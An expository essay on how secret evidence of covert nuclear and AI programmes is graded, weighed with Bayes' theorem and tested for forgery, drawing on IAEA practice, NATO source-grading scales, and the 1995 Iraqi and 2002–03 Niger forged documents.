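# Sharing and Verifying Secret Evidence of Covert Weapons and AI Programmes

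## Covert programmes, tips and the bodies that judge them

Several governments have worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in secret, and others have discovered some of these programmes through spies, defectors, intercepted messages and satellite photographs. Whoever obtains evidence of a rival's hidden programme must persuade outsiders to get an inspection or a sanction. These outsiders may be an international agency, an allied government, a regulator or sometimes the rival itself. They usually cannot see where the evidence came from, because the holder wants to protect its sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques that produced it. They have to judge the evidence anyway, knowing that a forger or an honest but mistaken informant could have produced something that looks much the same. Secret work on artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same difficulty.

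Such a file begins as a tip, which is an unverified report, from any source, that a covert programme exists. Much secret military research breaks no rule, so the word "covert" needs some care.

### When secrecy is a breach

The clearest cases arise under a treaty. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, a system of declarations, accounting checks and inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an independent intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, runs that system. These states must declare all their nuclear material, and omitting any is a breach even if nobody builds a bomb. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that rules on compliance, took up a case against Romania over a small amount of plutonium that the former regime had separated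 in 1985 without declaring it.

*Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) points out that the NPT forbids only explosive uses of nuclear material, because several states wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. A military purpose is therefore not a breach in itself. But a state cannot drop material from its declaration just by calling the work military, and it commits a breach if it hides the material from a body with a right to know about it.

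Under domestic law, that body is a regulator. A company is running a covert programme in this sense if it conceals a laboratory, or the training of a large AI model, from a regulator it is required by statute to report to, even if the regulator would have allowed the work.

Some states have no duty to declare anything. Joining the IAEA does not by itself bind a country to accept safeguards. Rockwood explains that inspection requires the state's consent, which it usually gives by signing a safeguards agreement. A state that has never consented can keep a reactor secret without breaking a promise to the inspectors. People still call such a project covert, and the state's neighbours may have good reason to worry about it, but they cannot have it inspected without that state's consent.

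A government's own secret AI project is in that position today. No AI treaty with a verification body, meaning an international organisation that checks compliance, is in force. The closest is a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, which the European Union made on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, explains that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Even then, it would not create an inspectorate. Portfolio describes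 the planned conference of parties as a forum for interpreting the convention and monitoring how states carry it out, without the powers of a court or a sanctioning authority.

Other initiatives are further off. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a world organisation for AI cooperation. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) lists cooperation and governance as the organisation's aims, but not inspection. The United Nations has a scientific panel, a Global Dialogue on AI and a new commission, whose mandate is practical rather than regulatory according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026). In September 2026, a group of 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call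 for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates no agency and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. Washington and Beijing have announced a channel for AI incidents, but it connects only those two governments.

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone no faster. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, describes a UN conference that gave itself until 2028 to work on a possible accord and made no commitment to binding rules. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to develop, within a year, a framework for AI risk with independent oversight. Researchers have begun to work out what an oversight body might check. In *Verification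 for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. We have to look to weapons control for experience of how inspectors and governments handle secret evidence in practice.

### Who finds and who inspects

Intelligence services supply many of the tips. They recruit informants and use national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and interception systems), which work without the observed country's help. Insiders, such as a scientist or a purchasing clerk, may know far more than any satellite can show and run the greatest personal risk by reporting it. They may approach a foreign intelligence service, a regulator at home or a verification body. A regulator can often compel a company to answer, but its powers rarely reach a foreign government.

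The accused party knows the truth better than any other actor, but has the strongest motive to misstate it. It also has legitimate secrets that a false accusation could force it to reveal. The Permanent Mission of Iran to the IAEA (2014) complained that news agencies and private groups had circulated information attributed to senior officials close to the IAEA. Whether or not Iran was being candid, a state with no covert programme would have the same worry about leaks if it let inspectors in.

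*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes a division of labour between national intelligence services and international bodies. National agencies are more flexible and better at uncovering the first signs of clandestine work. International organisations have a legitimacy in the eyes of states that no spy service can have, which allows them to inspect a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. Each is of limited use alone, because inspectors with no outside information would have to search a whole country, while an intelligence service with a strong suspicion but no access can only accuse.

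Intelligence services sometimes share their material with international inspectors. Acton observes that arms control agreements generally permit this and that the practice, though controversial, seems to have become more common, particularly during the IAEA's investigation of Iran. He sees risks for both the services and the inspectors but still judges the practice critical to effective verification. His case is persuasive, but it depends on the inspectors keeping the legitimacy that makes sharing intelligence with them worthwhile. They would lose that legitimacy if enough governments came to see them as an outlet for one side's intelligence.

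### The right to accept outside information

IAEA members had this same argument in 1991. For two decades, inspectors had concentrated on declared material at declared sites. The discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme then showed that such inspections could reveal little about a state willing to make incomplete declarations.

IAEA Director General Hans Blix told the Board in December 1991 that an agency relying only on what Baghdad provided would have been a "paper tiger". Maslov and Ustinov (2020), in *IAEA Verification Activities*, describe in detail the dispute that followed. Both were Russian diplomats in Vienna, writing in a personal capacity and critical of how the system has developed. Blix wanted to use the inspectors' own findings, public sources and whatever member states had learned through national means. He granted that a government might offer information for ulterior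 reasons, but thought it a bigger mistake to ignore the information. As a safeguard, a unit of two specialists, reporting directly to him, would analyse the material and recommend whether to use it. The agency could also first ask the state in question for an explanation.

Western governments backed Blix. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, objected that the plan would make the IAEA another Interpol, working from the files of national intelligence services, and would give those services' activities undeserved legitimacy. They also asked why one country's cheating should cast doubt on everyone else. In February 1992 the Board settled on a compromise. It reaffirmed the agency's right to obtain additional information and access additional locations, and confirmed that inspectors should verify that a declaration is complete as well as correct. It did not take up Blix's call on all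 members to hand over what they knew about violations elsewhere.

That compromise, together with a few older and newer texts, is the legal basis on which the IAEA accepts tips. Under Article VIII of the IAEA Statute, members should make available information they judge helpful, so a state may keep its evidence to itself. The safeguards agreements require inspectors to check for undeclared material, which would make little sense if they had to ignore outside evidence of it. Inspectors soon used such evidence in North Korea. They found through their own work that the country's declaration was inconsistent, then used satellite images from a member state's national technical means to identify two undeclared sites they wanted to visit. In February 1993 the Board, without taking a vote, called for access, but North Korea did not grant it. Maslov and Ustinov add that in 2010 a conference of all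 NPT members agreed by consensus to urge states with concerns about another's compliance to share them with the IAEA.

The IAEA calls such material third-party information. Here the term means information that one state provides about another, but the definition in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) also covers information from organisations and individuals, so an insider could write to the agency directly. Providing it is voluntary. Staff with the relevant expertise assess whether the source is credible, whether the technical content is accurate and whether the information is relevant to safeguards. They compare it with everything else the agency holds on the accused state, and any follow-up begins with that state. The agency reported that some third-party information has proved accurate and some has turned out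 to lack credibility.

The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* also stresses that third-party information is a very small part of what the agency has. By comparison, states send in around 700,000 entries in their nuclear accounting reports each year, according to the 2014 document. Maslov and Ustinov consider the small volume irrelevant, because in their view third-party information was the basis for almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance, of which they count six between 1991 and 2011. That looks overstated, because the Romanian case rested on what Romania's own new government had told the agency, and the North Korean one started with the inspectors' measurements. But they are right that volume is a poor measure, since one tip about a hidden plant can matter more than a year of routine accounting reports.

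A tip gives the IAEA no new right of entry, but it can give the agency a reason to use a right that the state has already granted. In its 2014 letter, Iran's mission argued that the IAEA's access to open-source information does not entitle it to demand anything beyond the safeguards agreement. This is correct, and the same would hold for a spy's report. But the usual agreement already lets the agency ask for a special inspection when it finds a state's own information and explanations inadequate.

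Governments still disagree about how much of the evidence the accused state and other members should see. Maslov and Ustinov put forward the Russian position that the agency should rely on third-party information, in planning inspections and above all in drawing conclusions, only if it is ready to defend that information in open discussion with member states. Western governments have dismissed this as micromanagement, but a state facing a serious charge can hardly answer evidence it has never seen. The drawback of the proposal is that inspectors could not use anything a supplier had given on condition of secrecy, which may well include the best evidence available.

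### Four questions about one file

People who argue over a secret document often slide between four separate questions:

1. Is it authentic? Did the person or office named on it really produce it? Its provenance, the record of where it came from and whose hands it passed through, bears mainly on this.
2. Is its content true?
3. Can the holder share it without giving away how it got it?
4. Will the recipient act on it?

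Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean the answer to the next is also yes. In an invented case, a clerk in country A's energy ministry gives country B a memo reporting that a hidden uranium enrichment plant is operating. The letterhead, signature and file number are genuine, so the memo is authentic. But the building is empty, and the memo is wrong because the plant's director lied to his minister to protect his budget.

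Suppose instead that the plant is running. The memo is now authentic and true, but Country B cannot share it, because only four officials received a copy and showing it to anyone would lead A's police straight to the clerk. Finally, suppose the clerk and her family are safely abroad. B passes the memo to the inspectors, but nothing happens because A never signed a safeguards agreement. Or A did sign one, but half the inspectorate's board remember an earlier tip from B that turned up nothing and refuse to press for access.

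Answering one of these questions does not necessarily settle the next. A forged document can describe a real programme, for instance when someone who knows about the programme but cannot prove it forges the evidence. Exposing the forgery discredits the document but does not establish whether the programme exists. The questions also require different people to answer them. A forensic examiner can assess ink, paper or file data, but engineers have to judge whether a centrifuge design would work. The service that owns the source decides whether to share the evidence, and whether to act on it is usually a political decision.

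How sure the recipient needs to be depends on what it plans to do with the memo. A government that plans to impose sanctions based on the memo needs to be confident that it is authentic and that its contents are true. An inspector may treat the same memo as a lead, information used only to decide where to look, and for that purpose only the address needs to be right.

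## How a tip is weighed

An inspectorate that receives dozens of tips a year has to choose which to follow up. NATO's intelligence officers start by giving each report two grades, one for the source and one for the information. They inherited this system from the British Admiralty, which devised it during the Second World War.

### Two grades for one report

Reliability means how trustworthy a source has been in the past. Credibility means how likely a piece of information is to be true, given everything else known. The definitions below paraphrase a 2003 NATO standard, which Valentina Dragos posted to a working group's forum.

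| Source | Reliability | Information | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: certainly from a different source than earlier information |
| B | Usually reliable: successful in the past, with some doubt in this case | 2 | Probably true: perhaps not independent, but earlier reports make it likely |
| C | Fairly reliable: occasionally used, deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
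| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports or conflicts markedly with known behaviour |
| F | Cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

An officer should grade the source's reliability (the letter) and the report's truth (the number) separately. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets a B2, while a report from the same source gets a B6 if its truth can't be judged.

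The officer grades the source and the information separately because a source's record can't settle whether a particular report is true. The clerk in the invented case above might have provided accurate memos for years and still pass on the lie that the plant's director told his minister, and a habitual liar may sometimes report something true. If the officer let the clerk's reputation raise the grade for her information, anyone who combined the two grades would count her reputation twice.

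*Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a US Army version of the source scale, with a note that an F means only that the source has no reporting history. Insiders often have none. An engineer who contacts a regulator only once, about a project that no one else has mentioned, should get an F6, although hers may be the best information the regulator ever receives. Readers who mistake F and 6 for bad marks will give her report the lowest priority.

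### How officers use the scale

Officers find it hard to judge the two grades independently. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, had 37 US Army captains who were near the end of an intelligence course complete the same paper exercises twice, two weeks apart. In one exercise, the captains estimated one of a report's two grades, which a computer fault had supposedly erased. Only ten treated the grades as independent, as the Army's manual required. The rest expected an A source to come with a 1, a B source with a 2, and so on. Afterwards, 24 of the 37 said they felt unable to make the two judgements independently.

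They also gave the information grade more weight than the source grade. Each captain saw 100 pairs of reports, in which one report had the better source and the other had the better information grade. They judged the one with the better information grade more likely to be true 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. On average, they gave a report graded E1 a 75% chance of being true and one graded A5 only 38%. This seems sensible, because a source's poor record matters less once someone else has confirmed the story.

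The captains agreed closely on how to rank the combinations, but not on what the words meant. "Possibly true" meant a probability of 40% to one captain and 80% to another, and "fairly reliable" covered the same range. An officer who writes "possibly true" and a colleague who reads it may therefore have very different probabilities in mind without either noticing. Samet excluded 12 other officers for incoherent answers, so officers in general may be less consistent than these results suggest.

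Samet summarises two earlier American studies of how officers assign the grades. In an Army field exercise, fewer than half of the reports carried ratings at all, and 74% of those ratings were B2, so the grade did little to distinguish one rated report from another. Officers on an intelligence course differed from the instructors' solution about half the time when grading information and roughly one time in seven when grading sources.

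More recently, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated combinations such as A5 and E1 on a 100-point slider. They gave the two grades roughly equal weight when asked how accurate the information was likely to be, but consistently favoured the better source when asked how trustworthy it was.

Some researchers would rather change the system than retrain its users. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, accepts that officers treat credibility as the main grade and proposes a formal procedure in which they rate the message first, then adjust that rating for the source's reliability. Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single number, the probability that the report is true given all available information, including the source's record. For a decision as serious as sanctions, Samet's idea is better because people can see when a number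 is wrong and argue about it, but it requires a method for arriving at the number.

### Putting numbers on a tip

Suppose a country requires companies to declare large AI clusters, meaning groups of AI chips wired together to train or run models. An inspector wonders whether a particular building hides an undeclared cluster. The numbers in this example are invented.

Before any tip arrives, she puts the probability at 2%. This is her prior. She then estimates how likely a tip would be in each case. If the building does hide a cluster, she expects a tip with probability 0.3. If it does not, she might still get one, through malice or error, with probability 0.03. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, here 10. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new odds:

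posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 2% equals odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying those odds by 10 gives 10 to 49, a probability of 10/59, or about 17%.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 similar buildings contain a hidden cluster, and that the inspector receives tips about 60 of them. She also receives tips about 294 of the 9,800 innocent buildings, so only 60 of the 354 tips are right. A tip should make her far more suspicious of a building, because it raises the chance of a hidden cluster from 2% to about 17%. But if she treated every such tip as proof, she would be wrong about five times out of six.

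Suppose a second tip arrives from someone with no connection to the first source, and the same two probabilities apply. The odds go up tenfold again, to 100 to 49, which is a probability of 67%.

Alternatively, the inspector can follow up the first tip alone with a physical check, such as measuring the heat the building gives off. Say the check is positive with probability 0.8 if the cluster is there and 0.05 if it is not. A positive result multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the probability from 17% to 77%. A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, and lowers the probability from 17% to 4%, which is still twice the prior because the check misses one real cluster in five.

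The inspector can multiply in this way only if the two pieces of evidence would not be wrong for the same reason. For example, the informant may have seen large cooling units on the roof of a cold store and guessed wrongly what the building was. Heat from the same units could also make the heat check positive. She would then need to know how often the check is positive at innocent buildings that have already prompted a tip, which might be much more than 5% of the time.

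Neither of the NATO grades is a likelihood ratio, so neither should be put straight into the formula. The credibility grade already takes account of everything else known, so it is closer to the posterior, and combining it with a prior would count the same background knowledge twice. The reliability grade does bear on the ratio, but it usually reflects a source's record on ordinary reports. Someone who has been right nine times out of ten about deliveries and staff changes is not 90% likely to be right about a secret cluster.

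### Circular reporting

The second tip raised the probability to 67% only because it was independent of the first. In circular reporting, one claim arrives through several channels and looks like independent confirmation. An informant may sell the same story to two intelligence services, or a service may pass a report to an ally that later sends it back in different words.

Suppose that, before hearing from a second channel, the inspector thinks there is a 70% chance that it only repeats the first. If it does, a second tip is certain after the first, whether or not the building hides a cluster. If the channel is independent, the earlier probabilities apply. The probability of a second tip is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79 if the cluster is there, and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.709 if it is not. The ratio of the two is only 1.11, so the second tip raises the probability of a cluster from 17% to about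 18.5%.

The second tip adds little, despite the 30% chance that its channel was independent. An independent channel would probably have produced no tip at all, so the arrival of one raises the chance that the channel is an echo from 70% to 97%. If the inspector had instead already studied the second tip and still thought it 70% likely to be a copy, she could take a weighted average of 17% and 67%, which is 32%. An analyst who warns that two reports are "possibly not independent" should therefore say whether she made that judgement before or after considering the second report.

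NATO's 2003 definitions reserved grade 1 for information that certainly came from a different source, so that one source's repeated claim would not count as confirmation. Newer doctrine calls that grade "completely credible", a label that no longer mentions other sources. Even the older wording had a gap, since a few sources could confirm each other by reporting the same highly improbable item, and Samet asked what a 1 would be worth in that case.

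Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether two reports come from the same source. Two intelligence services that both conceal an informant's name may never discover that they are paying the same person. The recipient of their reports can look for identical mistakes, since independent witnesses seldom get the same detail wrong in the same way. It can also ask each service whether its informant has talked to anyone else, which the service may be able to answer without naming the informant.

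### Priors and deceivers

The inspector could base her 2% prior on an estimate that one in fifty buildings with a similar power supply hides a cluster. She must set the prior without regard to the tip, or she will count the tip twice. The same applies to whatever drew her attention to the building. If she raised her prior because of its electricity consumption, she cannot later count that consumption as new evidence.

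Nobody has a dependable count of hidden programmes, so it makes sense to try several priors. If an inspector starts at 0.5%, the tip raises her estimate to 5% and a positive check then raises it to 45%. If she starts at 10%, the same evidence raises it to 53% and then 95%. Two inspectors who disagree this much about the prior may still agree on how much the tip should change their estimates, so they should report the prior and the likelihood ratio separately.

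A deceiver can mislead the inspector by changing the likelihoods. The figure of 0.03 for a false tip allows for ordinary malice and error, but a business rival or a hostile government might have a strong reason to frame the building's owner. If that raises the probability of a false tip to 0.15, the likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the tip raises the inspector's estimate only from 2% to 4%. If false tips become as likely as true ones, a tip should not change the estimate at all, however convincing it sounds. The owner of a real cluster might also disguise its heat, cutting the probability of a positive check from 0.8 to 0.3. A negative result would then lower the estimate only from 17% to 13%, so the owner would still deserve suspicion after passing the check.

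The right figures depend on who is offering the information. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, draws on his time as a CIA case officer. He writes that most "walk-ins", people who approach an intelligence service unasked, are fabricating information, planted by the other side, deranged or otherwise unhelpful, although many of the most valuable agents also began as walk-ins. He expects AI to make fabrication more common and harder to detect. An informant can give a language model the names of colleagues, an organisation chart and his own past reports, and get back plausible false intelligence. Mulligan notes that, until recently, making convincing fake photographs and documents usually required an intelligence agency's help.

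Mulligan gives no figures for how often this happens, but detail and polish should now count for less. They used to suggest that a report was true because they were hard to fake. Mulligan also imagines a state that generates ten fake phone calls for every genuine one of intelligence value. An eavesdropper who intercepted one of these calls at random would have a 1 in 11 chance of hearing a genuine one, and might need a human source to tell her whether it was real.

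### The coherent picture

Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's work on Iraq, weighed tips without using explicit probabilities. He describes his method in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations that the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) recorded with people who had worked on safeguards. He says the key is the "coherent picture", meaning everything an inspectorate already knows about a country. By 2002 his team had spent years visiting sites all over Iraq, and an information system preserved what they had learned even when staff left. They knew at least where Iraq had stood in 1998. When a defector or an intelligence service made a claim, they could quickly tell whether it was new or repeated something that had been true fifteen years before.

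Baute also insists on stating two scenarios. In one, the information is good and the agency can act on it. In the other, it is flawed, and the analysts have to work out what the flaw might be. He applies this to the agency's own evidence as much as to tips. Contamination can spoil a sample, a state's declaration can mislead, an analyst may lack the technical background to interpret a finding, and a third party may be spreading disinformation.

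In the worked example, considering the second scenario means asking where the 0.03 comes from. One possible explanation is that a dismissed employee is describing a cluster that the company planned but never built. This is more useful to the inspector than noting that the tip may be false, because such a person would know nothing about the building after he left. If the tip includes a correct detail from last month, that explanation fails.

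This discipline breaks down when analysts know which answer their superiors want. Baute thinks that is why the Niger documents, forged papers about an Iraqi uranium purchase, had passed through many hands in national governments before they reached him. He says that interpreting each piece of information to support a conclusion already drawn is lethal to credibility.

Analysis of competing hypotheses is a more formal version of what Baute recommends. The analyst lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. For the suspect building, the explanations might be a hidden cluster, a cold store mistaken for one, and a rival's fabrication. The tip fits all three, so she would need evidence that fits some of them and not others.

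American and British government handbooks recommend the method, which Dhami (2019) finds surprising because it has been tested so little. Dhami also points out that it departs from Bayes' theorem when some explanations are much more likely than others at the start. This applies to the building, where the prior probability of a cluster is 2%. An analyst who started by treating "cluster" and "no cluster" as equally likely would take a likelihood ratio of 10 to mean a 91% probability of a cluster, but with the 2% prior the probability is 17%. The early tests of the method also aren't much help in judging how well it handles tips, because they used numerical evidence that was assumed to be perfectly accurate, as Karvetski and Mandel (2023) observe in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*.

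### When the truth is surprising

A true report about something nobody suspected will conflict with what analysts already believe, just as a false one might. On the NATO scale, a report that conflicts with a target's established behaviour gets a 4 or a 5, even if the source is excellent. A false report that fits existing beliefs is more easily accepted. For example, the source called Curveball invented claims about an Iraqi biological weapons programme that many Western officials already believed existed.

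In the worked example, the picture of the country sets the inspector's prior. If the inspectorate's files show no sign that the country has ever obtained advanced chips in quantity, she starts at 0.1% instead of 2%. The same tip then raises her estimate to 1%, and a positive check raises it to 14%. She would reach the same low numbers even if smugglers had been bringing in chips unnoticed for two years and the cluster were real.

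When a tip contradicts an inspector's files, the contradiction alone doesn't show whether the tip is false or the files are incomplete. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq saw only what the country had declared, so an accurate tip about its hidden nuclear programme would have looked wrong. In 2002 the agency knew the country far better, and the claims that Iraq had resumed the programme were false.

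The inspector is right to start with a low probability, because most surprising claims of this kind are false. She would be wrong to then mark the source down because the claim is surprising, which counts the same doubt twice, or to stop looking. Baute says a report that totally contradicts the existing picture is "always worth digging into", through open sources, further collection and more questions, before the agency takes a politically sensitive step. She can also apply the second scenario to her own files by asking how old they are, who supplied them and which sites nobody has visited. A new AI inspectorate would have hardly any files at first, so it would have to give many of its first tips a 6.

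How far inspectors pursue a tip also depends on the consequences of finding nothing. In Iraq, they could go anywhere at any time. They had followed tips to many places with no nuclear connection, and Baute considered even a visit that found nothing at a capable site a good result, since it confirmed that all was well there. Elsewhere the IAEA's rights are narrower. Most countries have accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors into some undeclared places, at least to take environmental samples. In a country without one, the agency would need a special inspection, a power Baute describes as a "crown jewel" that has become unapproachable. A probability of 1% could easily justify a visit in Iraq, but the agency would rarely demand a special inspection on that basis.

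## How a document is tested for forgery

A tip sometimes comes with a document, such as a contract, a letter or the minutes of a meeting. An inspector must judge the document as well as the person who brought it, since a forger may have fooled an honest informant. Examiners ask where the document came from, whether its form is right, whether it contradicts itself or known facts, and whether its technical content makes sense. They also study the ink and paper, or the data in a digital file.

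An examiner usually learns more when a document fails a test than when it passes. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of genuine documents pass a test and 60% of forgeries also pass, because most forgers take care over that detail. If an examiner initially thinks a document is 50% likely to be genuine and it passes, she should raise her estimate only to 61%. If it fails, she should lower her estimate to 11%, because forgeries fail this test eight times as often as genuine documents. Passing several tests may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because a careful forger gets many details right.

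### From provenance to ink

A document's provenance is the easiest thing to ask about. The Christian Science Monitor's *Galloway papers deemed forgeries* recounts how its reporter obtained documents about supposed Iraqi payments to George Galloway, a British politician who denied receiving any. The seller, an Iraqi general, said he had captured them in a house once used by one of Saddam Hussein's sons. Another newspaper then bought papers from the same general and disputed their authenticity. A seller's bad record should lower an examiner's confidence in everything he supplies. A missing history is weaker evidence of forgery, because a genuine insider often has to hide how a document got out. A complete history shows who held the document, but one of those people may still have been deceived.

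An examiner tests a document's form by comparing its letterhead, layout, stamps, signatures and security markings with those on genuine papers from the same office and period. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) criticises the IAEA for apparently caring little about missing markings on papers about Iran. One oddity proves little, since offices use up old stationery and clerks make mistakes, but several in one letter are hard to explain innocently. A document with perfect form could still be a forgery if the forger had a real letter to copy.

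An examiner needs only the document to check its internal consistency, such as whether the weekdays match the dates, the sums add up and the reference numbers run in order. A forger can run the same checks before releasing it, so they catch only careless forgers.

Examiners next check the document against outside facts, such as whether the minister who signed it was in office and whether the law he cited was in force. A serious mismatch is strong evidence of forgery. A match with facts that anyone could have looked up is only weak evidence that the document is genuine, because a forger can mention a real journey in a false contract. A match with something that few people knew at the time is stronger evidence, although one of those people could be the forger.

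Specialists judge whether a document is technically plausible. A design that could not work may be a forger's invention, or it may come from a real scientist who made a mistake or exaggerated to impress his superiors. If the design would work, this shows only that its author understood the subject.

Physical forensics can be the most decisive test. If a letter dated 1990 contains a toner that nobody sold until 1998, somebody printed it later. Passing this test is less conclusive, because forgers can find old paper and a government can print a false document on its own machines. The examiner also needs the original, since a photocopy or fax loses most of the physical evidence. In 1995 and 2003, the IAEA had to judge papers about Iraq from copies.

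### The 1995 Iraqi papers

On 2 April 1995 the London *Sunday Times* reported on two single-page letters that looked like official Iraqi correspondence from the previous spring. The letters suggested that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA obtained copies two days later.

The documents' provenance was unclear from the start. The Independent relayed the newspaper's account that an Iraqi nuclear scientist, Khidir Hamza, had faxed it several pages before disappearing, but the IAEA's report, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note du Secrétaire général* (1995), describes an anonymous sender. In May a journalist in another country supplied three more documents on the same subject. The agency soon established that both sets had the same origin, so the second could not confirm the first, but it gave the examiners more to test.

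Investigators could compare the suspect papers with a large collection of genuine documents that inspectors had seized in Iraq in 1991. The technical terms in the papers did not match Iraqi usage, and errors in the layout suggested that someone had clumsily adapted authentic Iraqi documents. Names, titles, qualifications and organisation charts contained serious inaccuracies. Experts from states with nuclear weapons found parts of the supposed programme implausible, and some of it conflicted with what the IAEA knew about Iraq's progress before 1991.

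Besides examining the documents, IAEA staff interviewed Iraqi officials, private citizens and journalists, inspected sites and took highly sensitive environmental measurements. In July, about fifteen weeks after obtaining the first copies, the agency concluded that the documents were not authentic and that it had no credible evidence of the activities they described. It published the kinds of error it had found but kept the supporting material confidential because the matter was delicate, which also avoided giving future forgers a full list of errors to correct.

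A month later, in August, Iraq told IAEA officials visiting Baghdad about a secret effort it had begun shortly after invading Kuwait in 1990. This admission did not support the rejected papers, which described a revival in 1994. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the forgery that Iraq had nothing left to reveal.

### How the Niger claim reached the president

The papers about Niger were much cruder, and they spread much further. In October 2001 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. In February 2002 it supplied what it called the verbatim text of a July 2000 agreement for 500 tons a year of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that needs further processing before use in a reactor or a bomb. Many people believe the service was SISMI, Italy's military intelligence agency, although RFE/RL quotes an Italian analyst who doubts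 it.

The detail impressed analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) thought the sale unlikely, because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's uranium and Iraq would probably be caught. Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican, Wissam al-Zahawie, had visited Niger in February 1999, and earlier intelligence about his travel plans matched the new reports. But the visit did not show that anyone had signed a contract.

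American analysts had only the text of the agreement, so they could not test its form. On 9 October 2002, Elisabetta Burba, a reporter for the Italian magazine *Panorama*, gave copies of the papers to the US embassy in Rome on her editor's orders. The magazine had received the papers from a man who wanted €15,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Italians Debate Role in Operative's Saga*, Burba also went to Niger to check the story and concluded that it was unreliable.

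The embassy showed the papers to the CIA's officers in Rome, who did not keep copies, and sent a set to Washington. An INR analyst noticed an odd embassy stamp on the uranium agreement. The same stamp appeared on a companion document, which described a military campaign against the major powers that allied Iraq with Iran and was organised by Niger's embassy in Rome. INR offered copies to other agencies at a meeting on 16 October. The CIA's analysts did not pursue the copies because they thought they already had the full text. One set apparently reached another part of the CIA, where someone filed it in a vault.

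Meanwhile, officials were repeating the claim in papers and speeches. A National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the US agencies, repeated it on 1 October. INR's objection that such claims were "highly dubious" appeared about 60 pages away from the passage it concerned. A few days later the CIA persuaded the White House to cut a line about African uranium from a speech, explaining that one of the two mines was flooded and the French controlled the other.

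In mid-January 2003 INR warned the CIA that the papers were probably forgeries. A CIA officer reviewing the matter then found no copy to hand at the agency and obtained one within days. But on 28 January President George W. Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Saddam Hussein had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. Britain had published a similar claim the previous September. According to the CIA chronology attached to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, when the CIA raised doubts about that claim, the British replied that they had corroborating evidence but did not share it.

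The US Senate's intelligence committee investigated the affair and reported in 2004. Its *Niger Conclusions* accept that analysts could reasonably suspect a uranium deal until the papers arrived in October 2002. The committee faults the CIA for not seeking copies after that and, once it had them, for not examining them carefully enough to see obvious problems. It also found that nobody at the CIA had asked the White House to remove the sentence from the president's address.

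### What the inspectors found

Baute, at the IAEA, had asked the United States for details on 6 January. The Americans handed over copies on 4 February, warning that they could not confirm the reports. Baute was then travelling between New York, London and Moscow with the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei. In his conversations with PNNL, Baute recalls that on the day he finally had a couple of hours to read the dozen or so pages, it was obvious they were wrong.

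The documents failed several tests. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Another cited an outdated legal provision. The documents also had misspelled words, incorrect titles, faulty letterheads and irregular stamps. Unnamed sources told CNN (2003) that a letter dated October 2000 was on the stationery of a 1980s military government and carried the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years. They described the president's signature on another letter as "childlike".

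Baute's team made further checks before the agency announced anything. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March, in the IAEA statement *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, that staff had compared the papers' form, format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. They had also questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger and consulted outside experts, who agreed that the documents were not authentic. Inspectors interviewed al-Zahawie in Baghdad for 90 minutes. He told Time that they asked who had held the embassy's seal and where he had left it.

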